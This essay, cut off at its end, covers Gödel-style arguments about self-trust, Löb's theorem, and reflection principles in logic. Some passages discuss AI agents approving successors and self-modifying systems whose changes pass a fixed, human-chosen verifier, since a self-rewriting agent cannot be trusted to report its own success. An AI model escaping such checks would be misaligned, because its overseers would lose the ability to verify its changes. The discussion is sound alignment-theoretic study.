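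Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that if a formal system F matched our mathematical reasoning, we would be able to tell that it is sound. We would see that each axiom is true and each rule is valid, since we would hardly rely on rules that we find dubious. The philosopher David Chalmers considers this the weak point. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), he objects that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. One can write down axioms and rules that produce the same answers, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain, and we have no reason to expect that we could check them. Penrose replied that such an algorithm is logically possible but very unlikely to exist, because it would have to handle questions that go beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and nothing in our ancestors' lives could have selected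 for that. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity to understand, which seems right, but it does not show that the capacity is non-computable.

### The contradiction in knowing that one is sound

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a better argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F. Chalmers reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose I know that the theory F matches my reasoning, or for short, that I am F.
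2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the additional axiom "I am F". Adding a truth to a sound theory leaves it sound, so I know that F′ is sound.
4. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I am now F together with the knowledge that I am F, which is just F′. So I both can and cannot prove the sentence.

Penrose attributes the contradiction to line 1 and concludes that no formal theory matches human reasoning. He later insisted that it is enough to suppose that I am F, whether or not I know it. Chalmers, who credits discussions with McCullough, attributes the contradiction to line 2. He argues that the belief that I am sound leads to a contradiction on its own, even if no theory F exists.

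Write B(φ) for "I believe φ", and suppose that my beliefs satisfy the provability conditions P1 to P3 with B in place of □. That is, if I can assert φ, I can also assert that I believe it, and I know that I can do this and that I can draw simple inferences. Now suppose that I can also assert ¬B(⊥), "I do not believe a contradiction". This is weaker than the claim that I am sound. In a slightly condensed version of Chalmers's proof, I can assert every line:

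1. G ↔ ¬B(G). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to my not believing G.
2. B(G) → B(¬B(G)). If I believed G, I would also believe what follows from it by line 1.
3. B(G) → B(B(G)). This is P3.
4. B(G) → B(⊥). By lines 2 and 3, if I believed G, I would believe both B(G) and its negation.
5. ¬B(⊥). This is the assumption that I am consistent.
6. ¬B(G). This follows from lines 4 and 5.
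7. G. This follows from lines 1 and 6.
8. B(G). P1 gives this from line 7, and it contradicts line 6.

Apart from line 5, the assumptions are modest, and none of them requires a program that generates my beliefs. The diagonal lemma needs only some arithmetic and a way to express "I believe the sentence with code number n". Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know unassailably that we are.

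McCullough makes the same point about theories. No program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic, so adding them to the axioms of ZFC gives a theory that is not formal. But the language of set theory can still express that a given sentence is a theorem of this theory. That is enough for Gödel's argument, so if the theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's argument fails for the true sentences of arithmetic alone only because, as Tarski proved, the language of arithmetic cannot define which sentences they are.

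McCullough also gives a version of the argument without mathematics. Probes in a person's brain detect their beliefs. When an experimenter asks a yes-or-no question, a "yes" light flashes if the person believes the answer is yes, and a "no" light flashes if they believe it is no. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person believes it will, the "yes" light flashes instead, and if they believe it won't, the "no" light flashes, so they are wrong either way. Someone whose beliefs are all true must therefore have no belief about this. Neither light flashes, and the correct answer is no. But if this person were also convinced that all their beliefs are true, they could work out that answer, and believing it would make it false.

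A person whose beliefs form no formal theory may escape Löb's theorem as usually stated. But even if Penrose is right that people are not machines, they cannot consistently assert that their own beliefs are sound, as long as they can describe those beliefs and the beliefs satisfy P1 to P3. So not being machines would not explain how people can trust themselves. A failure of P1, P2 or P3 might explain it. Real people often fail to notice what they believe, and some logics deliberately weaken these conditions.

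Penrose thought this conclusion was far too drastic and offered a counterexample. He calls a sentence a P-sentence if it states that a certain computation never halts. His imagined reasoner asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else, but reflects in private on whatever it likes. It can consistently believe, in private, that all its assertions are true. The sentence that caused the trouble for Chalmers's reasoner is not a P-sentence here, so this reasoner never has to assert it.

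The example works, and it shows a difference between machines and other reasoners. A sound machine could also believe in private that its public assertions are true. But if it knows enough arithmetic, that belief will imply a P-sentence that it has not asserted and would have to keep private, namely that its assertions are consistent. Penrose's reasoner already asserts every true P-sentence, so it has none to keep private. Still, it trusts only its assertions, not its private reflections. If those reflections satisfy P1 to P3 and can describe themselves, Chalmers's argument applies to them. Penrose accepts that a system that believes in itself must restrict the sentences it judges. Mathematicians do not observe any such restriction. They would also like to trust their proofs of statements that do not have the form of a P-sentence, such as "there are infinitely many primes p for which p +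 2 is also prime".

Logicians later had trouble formalising Penrose's argument. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro finds that the argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowability, and that these notions make its premises inconsistent. In *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory can straightforwardly formalise the argument. Stern also constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but argues that the resulting argument is implausible.

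### What a knowing machine can know about itself

The logician William Reinhardt approached the question in the 1980s by writing down axioms for knowledge and asking which claims about oneself are consistent with them. Kφ means that the idealised mathematician knows φ. The axioms are those of PA together with four principles: the mathematician knows every logical truth, knows whatever follows by simple inference from what they know, knows only truths (Kφ → φ), and knows what they know (Kφ → KKφ). The mathematician also knows all these axioms, including Kφ → φ for every φ, which looks like asserted self-trust.

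The system is consistent. It avoids Chalmers's contradiction because K ("I know that") is an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does. The mathematician can assert "if I know that 7 is prime, then 7 is prime", and likewise for any other sentence. But the language has no formula for "I know the sentence with code number n", so the diagonal lemma cannot produce a sentence equivalent to the claim that the mathematician does not know it. Koellner notes that similar principles are inconsistent if K is instead a property of coded sentences.

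Reinhardt then distinguished three ways in which the mathematician might be a machine. In all three, being a machine means knowing exactly the statements that the machine produces.

| Claim | Consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| The mathematician is some machine. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician knows that they are some machine. | Yes (Carlson, 2000) |
| The mathematician is a certain machine and knows that they are that one. | No (Reinhardt) |

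Koellner works in an extension of these axioms that also covers truth. Gödel's disjunction is provable there, but the claim that the mind is a machine is consistent with the axioms, so no argument in the system can refute it. Timothy Carlson's result goes further and makes precise Benacerraf's suggestion that I may know that I am a machine, as long as I do not know which one.

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) proves that a machine that knows only truths cannot know both that fact and which program it is. Suppose the machine knows that its program is number e, so that it knows φ exactly if program e lists φ. The formula "program e lists this sentence" then expresses what the machine knows, and the diagonal lemma applies again. It gives a sentence φ that is true exactly if program e does not list it, and so exactly if the machine does not know it. If φ were false, the machine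 would know φ, and since it knows only truths, φ would be true. So φ is true. If the machine knows that it knows only truths, it can follow this argument, and then it knows φ. But then program e lists φ, so φ is false, which is a contradiction.

A truthful machine can therefore know that it is truthful or know its own program, but not both. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) uses a standard theorem about self-referential programs to construct a machine with complete knowledge of its own program. Everything this machine knows is true, but it does not know that it is truthful.

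The parent in the tiling model has to reason about its successor's program, which is also its own program if the successor is a copy. People have never read their own programs, and this difference might explain how they could assert their own truthfulness without contradiction.

There are two reasons for caution. First, people can talk about sentences as well as use them. They can say "I know the theorem on page 40", which the operator K does not allow. McCullough's example is "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose", which does not refer to a program. So not knowing one's own program prevents one way of deriving the contradiction, but not this one. Second, Alexander reports results about machines arranged in an order, each of which knows the programs of those below it and knows that they are truthful. Such machines exist if every descending path in the order ends. If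 some path descends forever, no such machines can also know some elementary facts about infinite orderings. An endless line of successors, each approved by the one before, would be such a path.

### Trusting a description of oneself

Suppose someone gives a mathematician an enormous program that produces exactly the theorems the mathematician can prove, but the mathematician doesn't realise this. Whether they can trust the program depends on what they trust it to do.

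A mathematician whose beliefs form a formal theory may be able to prove, under some descriptions of that theory, that it never contradicts itself. Take a program that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) and prints each theorem it finds, unless it has already printed the theorem's negation. Since PA is consistent, the program withholds nothing and prints exactly the theorems of PA. PA can prove that the program never prints both a sentence and its negation, because the program checks for this before printing. But PA cannot prove that the program prints every theorem of PA, since that would prove PA's own consistency. So a reasoner in PA can trust the program's consistency only because it cannot recognise the output as its own list of theorems. Rosser's provability formula works in a similar way and is equally doubtful as a form of self-knowledge.

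If PA is consistent, however, it cannot prove, for each φ, that if the program prints φ, then φ. Suppose it could, and let G be a sentence equivalent to "the program does not print G". If the program printed G, then G would be true and the program would not print it. This reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves that the program does not print G, and hence proves G. But the program prints everything PA proves, so it eventually prints G, and PA can prove that it has. PA would then be inconsistent. The argument does not assume that PA recognises the program, and it applies to any other formal theory that contains basic arithmetic. This is why Gödel's hidden theory has to stay unproved as well as unrecognised. If Reinhardt's idealised mathematician is a machine, they assert that everything they know is true, but cannot prove the same of a program that lists exactly what they know.

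Real mathematicians can also come to trust the program through outside evidence. They might test it on ten thousand problems, find no mistakes, and decide that it is sound. Chalmers points out that this involves no contradiction, which would arise only if F could establish its own soundness without outside evidence. Trusting the program adds to the mathematicians' beliefs, so the program now matches only what they believed before the tests. People can therefore trust a snapshot theory of their own beliefs, but each time they do, their beliefs form a new theory that the old evidence does not cover.

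### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Similar mathematics limits what people can expect of a machine that they trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

- **Accuracy.** The system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". If it uses randomness, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be right.
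- **Trust.** Some group of people assume that the system is accurate. Their grounds can be proofs, tests or anything else, and they may be mistaken.
- **Human-level reasoning.** Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The main proof concerns deciding whether a program halts on every input. Given a system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that takes two inputs, another program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. Their program checks whether the record is genuine and whether it ends with the verdict that P always halts. If either check fails, the program stops at once. Otherwise, it runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's result.

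If A is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs P only after A has correctly judged that P halts. People who trust A can therefore prove in a few lines that the program halts. But A can never reach that verdict, because someone could then run the program with itself as P, along with the record of A's verdict, and it would have to return something different from what it returns.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from Lucas's and Penrose's because they do not claim that people surpass every machine. The advantage comes from trusting A, and a second machine that assumed A was accurate could write the same proof. If A makes mistakes, the program may not halt, in which case people who trusted A would have "proved" a falsehood. If A matched a mathematician who trusted it, the mathematician could prove something that they cannot prove. An accurate mathematician therefore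 cannot reason from trust in a program that still matches them. This is the same conclusion as for PA's printing program, reached without formal theories.

The result concerns worst cases. It produces one contrived problem for each system, and the system may solve almost every other problem that anyone cares about. Its designers can add the missing answer, but the improved system will have a new problem that it can't solve. The definition of accuracy is also so strict that no human mathematician satisfies it.

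Panigrahy and Sharan relax the standard of accuracy in one theorem, which covers systems that always finish and whose answers are roughly calibrated. When such a system answers "halts" with some probability, the true probability of halting must be within 0.25 of that figure, and the same goes for "does not halt". For every such system, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. People who trust the system's calibration can prove that the program halts with at least that probability. Allowing probabilities therefore does not remove every limit of this sort, even with such a loose standard of accuracy.

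## Relying on a rule of reasoning without asserting that it is sound

A mathematician who has proved p and "if p then q" then asserts q, usually without asking whether such steps preserve truth. Similarly, PA has a rule that allows a proof containing p and "if p then q" to continue with q, and no axiom of PA states that the rule is sound. Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about itself, so it might never restrict a reasoner that trusts itself only by following rules.

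### A rule and an axiom

There are two ways to build trust into a theory T. One is to add the soundness schema, which gives T the axiom □φ → φ for every φ. The other is to add a rule that lets T infer φ from □φ. The rule applies only when □φ is already a theorem, but the axiom is a conditional sentence, so T can also use it to reason from the assumption that φ is provable.

Löb's proof depends on reasoning of that hypothetical kind. By line 7, T has shown that if S is provable, then φ is provable. The axiom turns this into "if S is provable, then φ", and φ follows a few lines later. The rule does not allow that step, because T has proved only that φ is provable if S is.

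If everything T proves about provability is true, the rule adds no theorems, since a proof of □φ then guarantees that a proof of φ exists. But the rule can make an unsound theory inconsistent. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, yet it proves that 0 = 1 is provable, so adding the rule would let it prove 0 = 1. People who follow the rule therefore depend on T's theorems about provability being true, even if they never say so.

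The mathematician Nik Weaver defends this kind of rule but not the axiom. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, argues that anyone who has actually shown that a statement has a proof is entitled to assert it. The axiom endorses all proofs at once, including proofs that use the axiom, and Weaver considers this circular. A reasoner can adopt the rule gradually, by first accepting proofs that use it once, then proofs that use it twice, and so on. (Weaver had pressed a related point in 2005, in an argument about ordinals.)

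But the parent in the tiling model also needs the hypothetical reasoning. It has to decide now whether to build a successor, so it must work out what would be true if the successor found a proof that some action achieves the goal. A rule that applies only after the proof has been found can't help the parent make that decision.

### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

Weaver describes a simpler difficulty in Muehlhauser's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014). An agent may build a spaceship only after proving that the ship won't blow up. The proof is tedious, so the agent writes a program to find and check it, and proves that the program works correctly. When the program reports success, the agent knows that a proof exists, but it cannot infer that the ship is safe. It still has to go through the proof line by line, although it already knows that every line will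 be correct.

Weaver's first remedy changes the agent's criterion for action but not its theory. The agent may act if it has proved that the action is safe, or that the action is provably safe, or that it is provable that the action is provably safe, and so on. It never infers safety from provable safety, so there is no conflict with Löb's theorem. If PA's theorems about provability are true, an agent that reasons in PA takes no extra risk, because any action that meets the relaxed criterion can also be proved safe outright in PA.

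The relaxed criterion still forbids some actions that seem justified. Weaver imagines that the agent can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time, is true, and that there is a proof of the ship's safety if the hypothesis is false. The agent can therefore prove that the ship is either safe or provably safe, but it may not build the ship because it has not proved either one separately.

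Fallenstein and Yudkowsky noticed another failure when Weaver's idea came up at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Suppose the agent finds a theorem prover that displays a sentence once the prover has established it by the relaxed standard, which allows a proof, a proof that there is a proof, or any longer series. When the prover displays a lemma, the agent can prove that the prover is some number of steps n away from a proof of the lemma, but it does not know n. Its criterion requires a proof for one particular number, so it cannot use the lemma, even though it would have accepted the lemma on the same grounds as the prover did. The agent could use the lemma if the prover also displayed n.

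### The infinite chain of thesis advisers

Fallenstein came to think that the agent might be right to refuse, and explained why with a parable. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem. Asked for the proof, she says she heard it from her thesis adviser. She has established that her adviser reasons in exactly the same system as she does and states only carefully checked results. The adviser heard the theorem from her own adviser, who had heard it from his. In this world history has no beginning, and the chain of advisers goes back for ever. Each of them has "proved" the theorem by showing that the previous one proved it, but nobody has ever proved it directly.

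PA prevents this because a reasoner in PA cannot infer a theorem merely from the fact that another reasoner in PA has proved it. Each adviser would have to use a weaker theory than her student, and Fallenstein was fairly sure that such a chain must end. Weaver's count of steps also makes the chain end, but it lets everyone in the chain use the same theory. If one prover displays a lemma with the number 1584, another prover that takes the lemma from it must display it with at least 1585. The number falls at each step back along the chain, so the chain must reach someone who did the proof.

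Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the problem arises only in an infinite world, and replied that ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds. If a principle of trust allowed the advisers to accept a false theorem in such a world, someone could turn the story into a formal proof of a contradiction.

A mathematician who cites a lemma rarely knows how many others took it on trust before them. Human history is finite, so a chain of citations must either end or go round in a circle, but it could end with someone who misremembered the result. One reader suggested that people should ask for the actual proof every so many steps and then vouch for it themselves, and thought that people already do roughly this. This is sensible for claims made in the past, but nobody can yet ask for the proofs of future successors.

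### Whether practical self-trust is enough to build a successor

Weaver's more elaborate proposal adds the notion of a *warranted* statement to the agent's theory. A statement is warranted if it has a perfect rational justification. The extended theory can prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are warranted, but it cannot infer from this that they are true. The agent may then act on "it is warranted that the ship is safe" just as it would on "the ship is safe". This deals with the Riemann example, because the ship's safety is warranted in both cases. However, the theory has to give up the assumption that every statement is either warranted or not warranted. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is warranted.

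But a successor that acts for itself remains a problem, because the first agent has to endorse every judgment the successor might make. Weaver's agent can do this by counting down. If it accepts nine layers of "it is warranted that", it can approve a successor that requires eight, which can approve one that requires seven. The sequence of successors eventually ends, as the stack of theories above ZFC did. Weaver can extend it indefinitely only by starting from a "nonstandard" number, which the theory treats as an ordinary number but from which one can subtract 1 forever without reaching zero. He admits that this solution is odd and doubts that the problem, as it stands, has a normal one. The easy way to avoid the problem is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only as an assistant that proves theorems.

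In 2021, the LessWrong essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* led to a long exchange about the same question. A critic asked what an agent does differently because it believes, from outside its logic L, that L is sound. If the agent uses "L is sound" as a premise, it reasons in a stronger logic. Like the parent with PA plus the soundness schema, it can then trust agents that use only L, but not a copy of itself. If the belief is instead "L together with this belief is sound", adding it to L usually produces a contradiction.

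The essay's author replied that the belief was not a premise. A chess program follows the rules of chess without containing an assumption that they are right. Likewise, the successor need not believe anything about L as long as it produces valid proofs in L, which the first agent will accept from any source. The critic answered that the difficulty is trusting proofs before seeing them, and that nobody had doubted an agent could accept a proof it was shown. And if the first agent may act only on proofs in L, it must prove in L that delegating is a good idea, which is the original obstacle.

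The author thought a notion of trust was plainly faulty if it did not let agents trust themselves, and that whether a successor would act well on its reasoning was a separate question. The critic thought this second question was the main one, but later admitted to having insisted too stubbornly on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. By the end, the author still had not described an agent that decides to delegate in some new way.

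The critic had the better argument. Practical self-trust is enough for using a successor's proofs, but not for approving in advance whatever the successor will do. Another reader proposed wrapping the successor in a program that checks each proof before the successor acts on it, with further wrappers for later successors. This would be safer, but it would make the successor another of Weaver's assistants, limited to actions it can justify in a language that the checker already accepts. A department that hires a number theorist gives the newcomer more freedom. The department makes a general judgment about work that nobody has done yet, which goes beyond the rule "accept what has been proved".

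### Theories with too little arithmetic

A reasoner could also escape Löb's theorem by lacking something the theorem requires, such as some arithmetic. Any theory can include an axiom that means "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one". Adding such an axiom to PA produces a contradiction, but in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001), the logician Dan Willard constructs weaker theories that contain such an axiom and are consistent.

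The main thing they give up is the ability to prove that every two numbers have a product, though they can still express "z is the product of x and y". This keeps them from proving quickly that enormous numbers exist. With multiplication, starting from 2 and squaring a hundred times gives a number with about 10³⁰ binary digits. Roughly, Gödel's argument requires numbers that grow fast, because the code for a proof about proofs is much larger than the codes of the proofs it describes.

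Theories of this kind that assume any two numbers have a sum can verify only that a restricted style of proof, without the usual shortcuts through lemmas, never leads to a contradiction. To verify this for ordinary proofs, a theory must drop that assumption, and even the assumption that every number has a successor. With suitable rewording, Willard's theories can still prove everything PA proves of the form "every number has this property", where a finite calculation can check the property for any given number.

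Some of these theories prove more about themselves than their own consistency. For any claim that a number with some checkable property exists, they prove that if the theory proves the claim, the claim is true. Such a theory can show that an agent using the same theory will never prove 2 + 5 = 8, whereas PA cannot show this about an agent using PA. For other statements, Willard's "tangibility reflection principle" guarantees that a provable statement holds when its claims about "every number" are limited to numbers of reasonable size. In one version, a number is of reasonable size if some other number is more than twice as large.

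Willard proves that no consistent theory can have the complete soundness schema if it proves what PA does about subtraction and division, even if it has no sums, products or successors.

Willard asks how human beings find the energy and desire to think when no conventional system of axioms can safely assume its own consistency. He answers, partly, that people can assume that what they prove holds for numbers of reasonable size. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, adds that practical problems such as global warming do not require short proofs that gigantic numbers exist.

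It is hard to believe that human self-trust works this way, even though nobody needs the principles these theories give up to design a wind turbine. Anyone who has learned long multiplication thinks that every two numbers have a product, and mathematicians use lemmas constantly. The theories are also delicate. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that the construction can fail if the theory adopts every statement of the form "φ or not φ" as an axiom instead of proving it. Having them as axioms makes some proofs shorter, which is enough to make Gödel's theorem apply again. People's confidence in their own consistency does not seem to depend on such a small difference.

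### Beliefs that one does not know one has

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach (2024) looks for the missing condition in self-knowledge instead of arithmetic. Ahrenbach considers agents that understand sentences about their own beliefs, such as "if I know that this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". Most people can understand such a sentence, so Ahrenbach wants any logic of human belief to allow it. Löb's theorem then applies to an agent's beliefs if the agent draws simple inferences, believes every theorem of the logic, and has *positive introspection*. Positive introspection, which is P3 with "believe" in place of "prove", means that whenever the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.

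The standard logics of knowledge and belief include positive introspection and an axiom that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. By Löb's theorem, these logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In the first, an agent that believes φ must not believe that it doesn't know φ. The second is more lenient and requires only that the agent not *know* that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the principle that agents believe they know whatever they believe as overconfident. That principle would also bring back positive introspection. In both logics, the agent believes that it has no contradictory beliefs, but it is not committed to believing that all its beliefs are true.

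However, Ahrenbach's account of knowledge still leads to a contradiction without positive introspection. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let D be the sentence "I do not know D". As in Alexander's proof about machines that know their own programs, D must be true if the agent knows only truths. The agent can prove this, so by the rule it knows D, which contradicts D.

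This is Montague's paradox, and the argument never uses positive introspection. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) argues that paradox arises even without the necessitation rule. Ahrenbach's logics block the proof of Löb's theorem, but they are still inconsistent with the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach wants. This argument does not apply to the axioms for belief alone, because they do not state that beliefs are true.

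People plausibly lack positive introspection in general. For example, someone may learn from an old friend that they have always assumed the worst of their brother. It is much less plausible that people lack it for the conclusions of a proof, since a mathematician who has just written one out can say what it proves. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees with Chalmers that confidence in one's own consistency leads to contradiction, for people as well as machines, but adds the condition that one is aware of one's beliefs. So a person might keep that confidence without contradiction by losing track of their beliefs. But this would be a strange foundation for self-trust, and it would not help the parent, which can approve a successor only by working out what the successor will accept.

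### Keeping one level fixed

Some software replaces parts of its own reasoning and avoids the obstacle by keeping one part fixed. The theorem prover Milawa starts with a small verifier, a program that checks proofs. Users can install a different verifier if they supply a proof that it accepts only theorems the old verifier would accept given some proof. The new verifier may accept proofs in a more powerful language, and users can later replace it in the same way.

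Fallenstein explained why this works in the comments on *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*. Milawa keeps the code that replaces one verifier with another at a protected level, which the verifiers cannot change. The proof therefore only has to cover the theorems that the new verifier accepts, and not what the replacement code will do afterwards. Fallenstein thought this design could suit an AI that helps programmers with low-level tasks, provided that only the humans could alter the protected level. To Fallenstein, it seemed a poor design for an AI that acts in the world, because it would bind the AI to one architecture and assume a clean boundary between the AI and its surroundings.

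Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a similar discipline for all programs that modify themselves. A *proposer*, which can be a person or a language model, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. A *gate*, ideally a small and trusted checker, accepts or refuses the change. Amin argues that self-modifying programs came to be seen as impossible to reason about because such checking used to be impractical, and that this is changing.

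Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level determines how the level below it works. A user changes the rule for applying functions so that a number can act as "multiply by this number". Afterwards, (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate accepts the change because the proof checker Lean has verified a proof that the new rule extends the old one without disturbing it. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for that change. The gate's criteria can also change, but only through the gate one level up.

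The tower still requires trusting something. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, stays outside the changes it judges. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own methods and tools for finding proofs, while a fixed copy of Lean decides which proofs count. The paper's reason is that nobody can trust a self-rewriting agent to report its own success. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if the mechanism that selects successors can itself change, its earlier guarantees need checking again. In all these designs, the people who chose the checker are the ones trusting it, and the agent only has to obey it.

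Some human learning resembles a change of verifier in Milawa. A student who learns a shortcut for summing a series can derive it from methods they already accept, so the shortcut doesn't let them prove anything they couldn't prove before. But mathematicians have also adopted new axioms to prove more than they could from the old ones, and any such axiom would fail Milawa's test.

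## Extending trust step by step through stronger theories

A mathematician who thinks PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth should be willing to add an axiom stating that whatever PA proves is true, which seems a small further commitment. PA cannot prove this, so adding it gives a stronger theory. The mathematician should then be willing to add the same kind of axiom for the stronger theory, and so on. Each new axiom concerns only an earlier theory, so no theory in the sequence asserts its own soundness, and Löb's theorem does not rule out any of the steps.

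### Building the sequence

Given a theory T, let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. Logicians usually add a stronger, "uniform" version of the schema, which has the axiom "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for each property φ that the language can express. A single axiom of this version covers infinitely many sentences, while each axiom of the ordinary schema covers only one.

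The theory T+ω comes after all the theories T+n and combines their axioms. For any particular n, it proves that T+n is sound. But it cannot prove the single statement that every T+n is sound, because that would amount to proving its own soundness. The next theory, T+(ω+1), adds that statement as an axiom.

The labels are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past all the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2, and eventually ω·2, ω·3, ω² and ω^ω. One can go up forever, but every descent ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω lands on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

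### What one step adds

Goodstein's theorem shows how much a single step to a stronger theory can add. The number 4 can be written with powers of 2 as 2². Replacing every 2 with a 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. Written with powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. Large exponents have to be written out in the same way. The next terms are 60 and 83. The sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The sequence from 4 takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps.

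The proof turns each term of the sequence into an ordinal by replacing the current base with ω. 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base has no effect on the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore keep falling, so they reach 0, and the sequence does too.

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. But it cannot prove that if, for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0, then for every n the sequence from n does reach 0. That conditional is an axiom of PA+1, so PA+1 proves the theorem. The ordinary schema would not be enough, because its axioms for individual starting numbers yield only what PA already proves.

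Hardly anyone who knew that PA proves every instance of a general claim would doubt the claim itself. This suggests that people accept reflection principles when they come across them, even if they have never stated one.

### Every arithmetical truth, with the right notation

To specify T+ω as a formal theory, one needs a program that lists the theories below it, and the same holds for later stages. Different programs can describe the same ordinal, and the choice of program affects what the resulting theory proves.

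Alan Turing introduced these sequences in 1939. He considered sentences of the form "every number has this property", where a finite calculation can check the property for any given number. He proved that if such a sentence is true, the theory at stage ω+1 proves it, given a suitable program for that ordinal. He conjectured that every other true sentence of arithmetic is also provable at some stage. In 1962, Solomon Feferman showed that this is false for the ordinary soundness schema but true for the uniform version.

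This sounds as if a mathematician could settle any arithmetical question by repeatedly trusting what they already accept. Turing's case shows why they can't. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program lists the theories T, T+1, T+2 and so on, but checks another even number before each new entry. If it ever finds a counterexample, it lists a different theory. Call the combination of everything it lists U, and let U+1 be U plus the soundness schema for U. The different theory is U+1 itself. (The definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma allows it.)

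In U+1, one can now prove Goldbach's conjecture without any number theory:

1. Suppose there is a counterexample. Then the program lists U+1, so U contains all the axioms of U+1.
2. One of those axioms implies that U is consistent. So U proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.
3. But U+1 has the soundness of U as an axiom, so U is consistent.
4. So there is no counterexample.

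If the conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample, U is T+ω, and the proof is correct. If the conjecture is false, U+1 is inconsistent and its proof is worthless. So to know whether this choice of program gives a correct proof, one must already know whether the conjecture is true.

In *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger give a short proof of the general result, and the same thing happens in their proof. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a program for an ordering in which every descent ends if and only if φ is true. Roughly, the ordering comes from a search for a refutation of φ, and a search that goes on forever gives an infinite descent. They then add reflection principles along the ordering, with one more step at the top. The resulting theory proves that induction works along the ordering, and from that it proves φ. The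 construction doesn't require φ to be true. If φ is false, the ordering has an infinite descent and the theory still proves φ.

Feferman's own proof was much harder. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), it uses reflection along a carefully chosen notation to imitate a rule with infinitely many premises. The rule infers "every number has P" from P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. No person could apply it directly, and choosing the notation is no easier.

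The new proof also gives exact bounds. Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is". If a true sentence begins with "for every" and has 2n+1 alternating blocks, some ordering of length ω^n + 1 is enough to prove it. For each n ≥ 1, some true sentence with only 2n blocks has no proof along any ordering of length ω^n or less. For example, "for every number there is a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime" has two blocks. If it is true, an ordering of length ω+1 is enough to prove it, but some other true sentences of the same form have no proof along an ordering of length ω.

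With the stricter notations that Turing and Feferman used, every arithmetical truth can be proved at some step below ω^ω, and no smaller bound works. Feferman's earlier bound was ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues regard any such bound as a negative result, because it means the number of steps needed to reach a truth is a poor measure of its strength. The number of steps is informative with natural notations. But the theories below ω^ω in a natural notation together form a single formal theory, which by Gödel's theorem cannot prove some arithmetical truths.

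Feferman also found single paths through the notations along which reflection eventually proves every arithmetical truth. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that no formula of arithmetic defines any of these paths, even with "there is a set of numbers such that" added at the front. Feferman stressed that the completeness results therefore have little significance for what anyone can know.

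### Whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness

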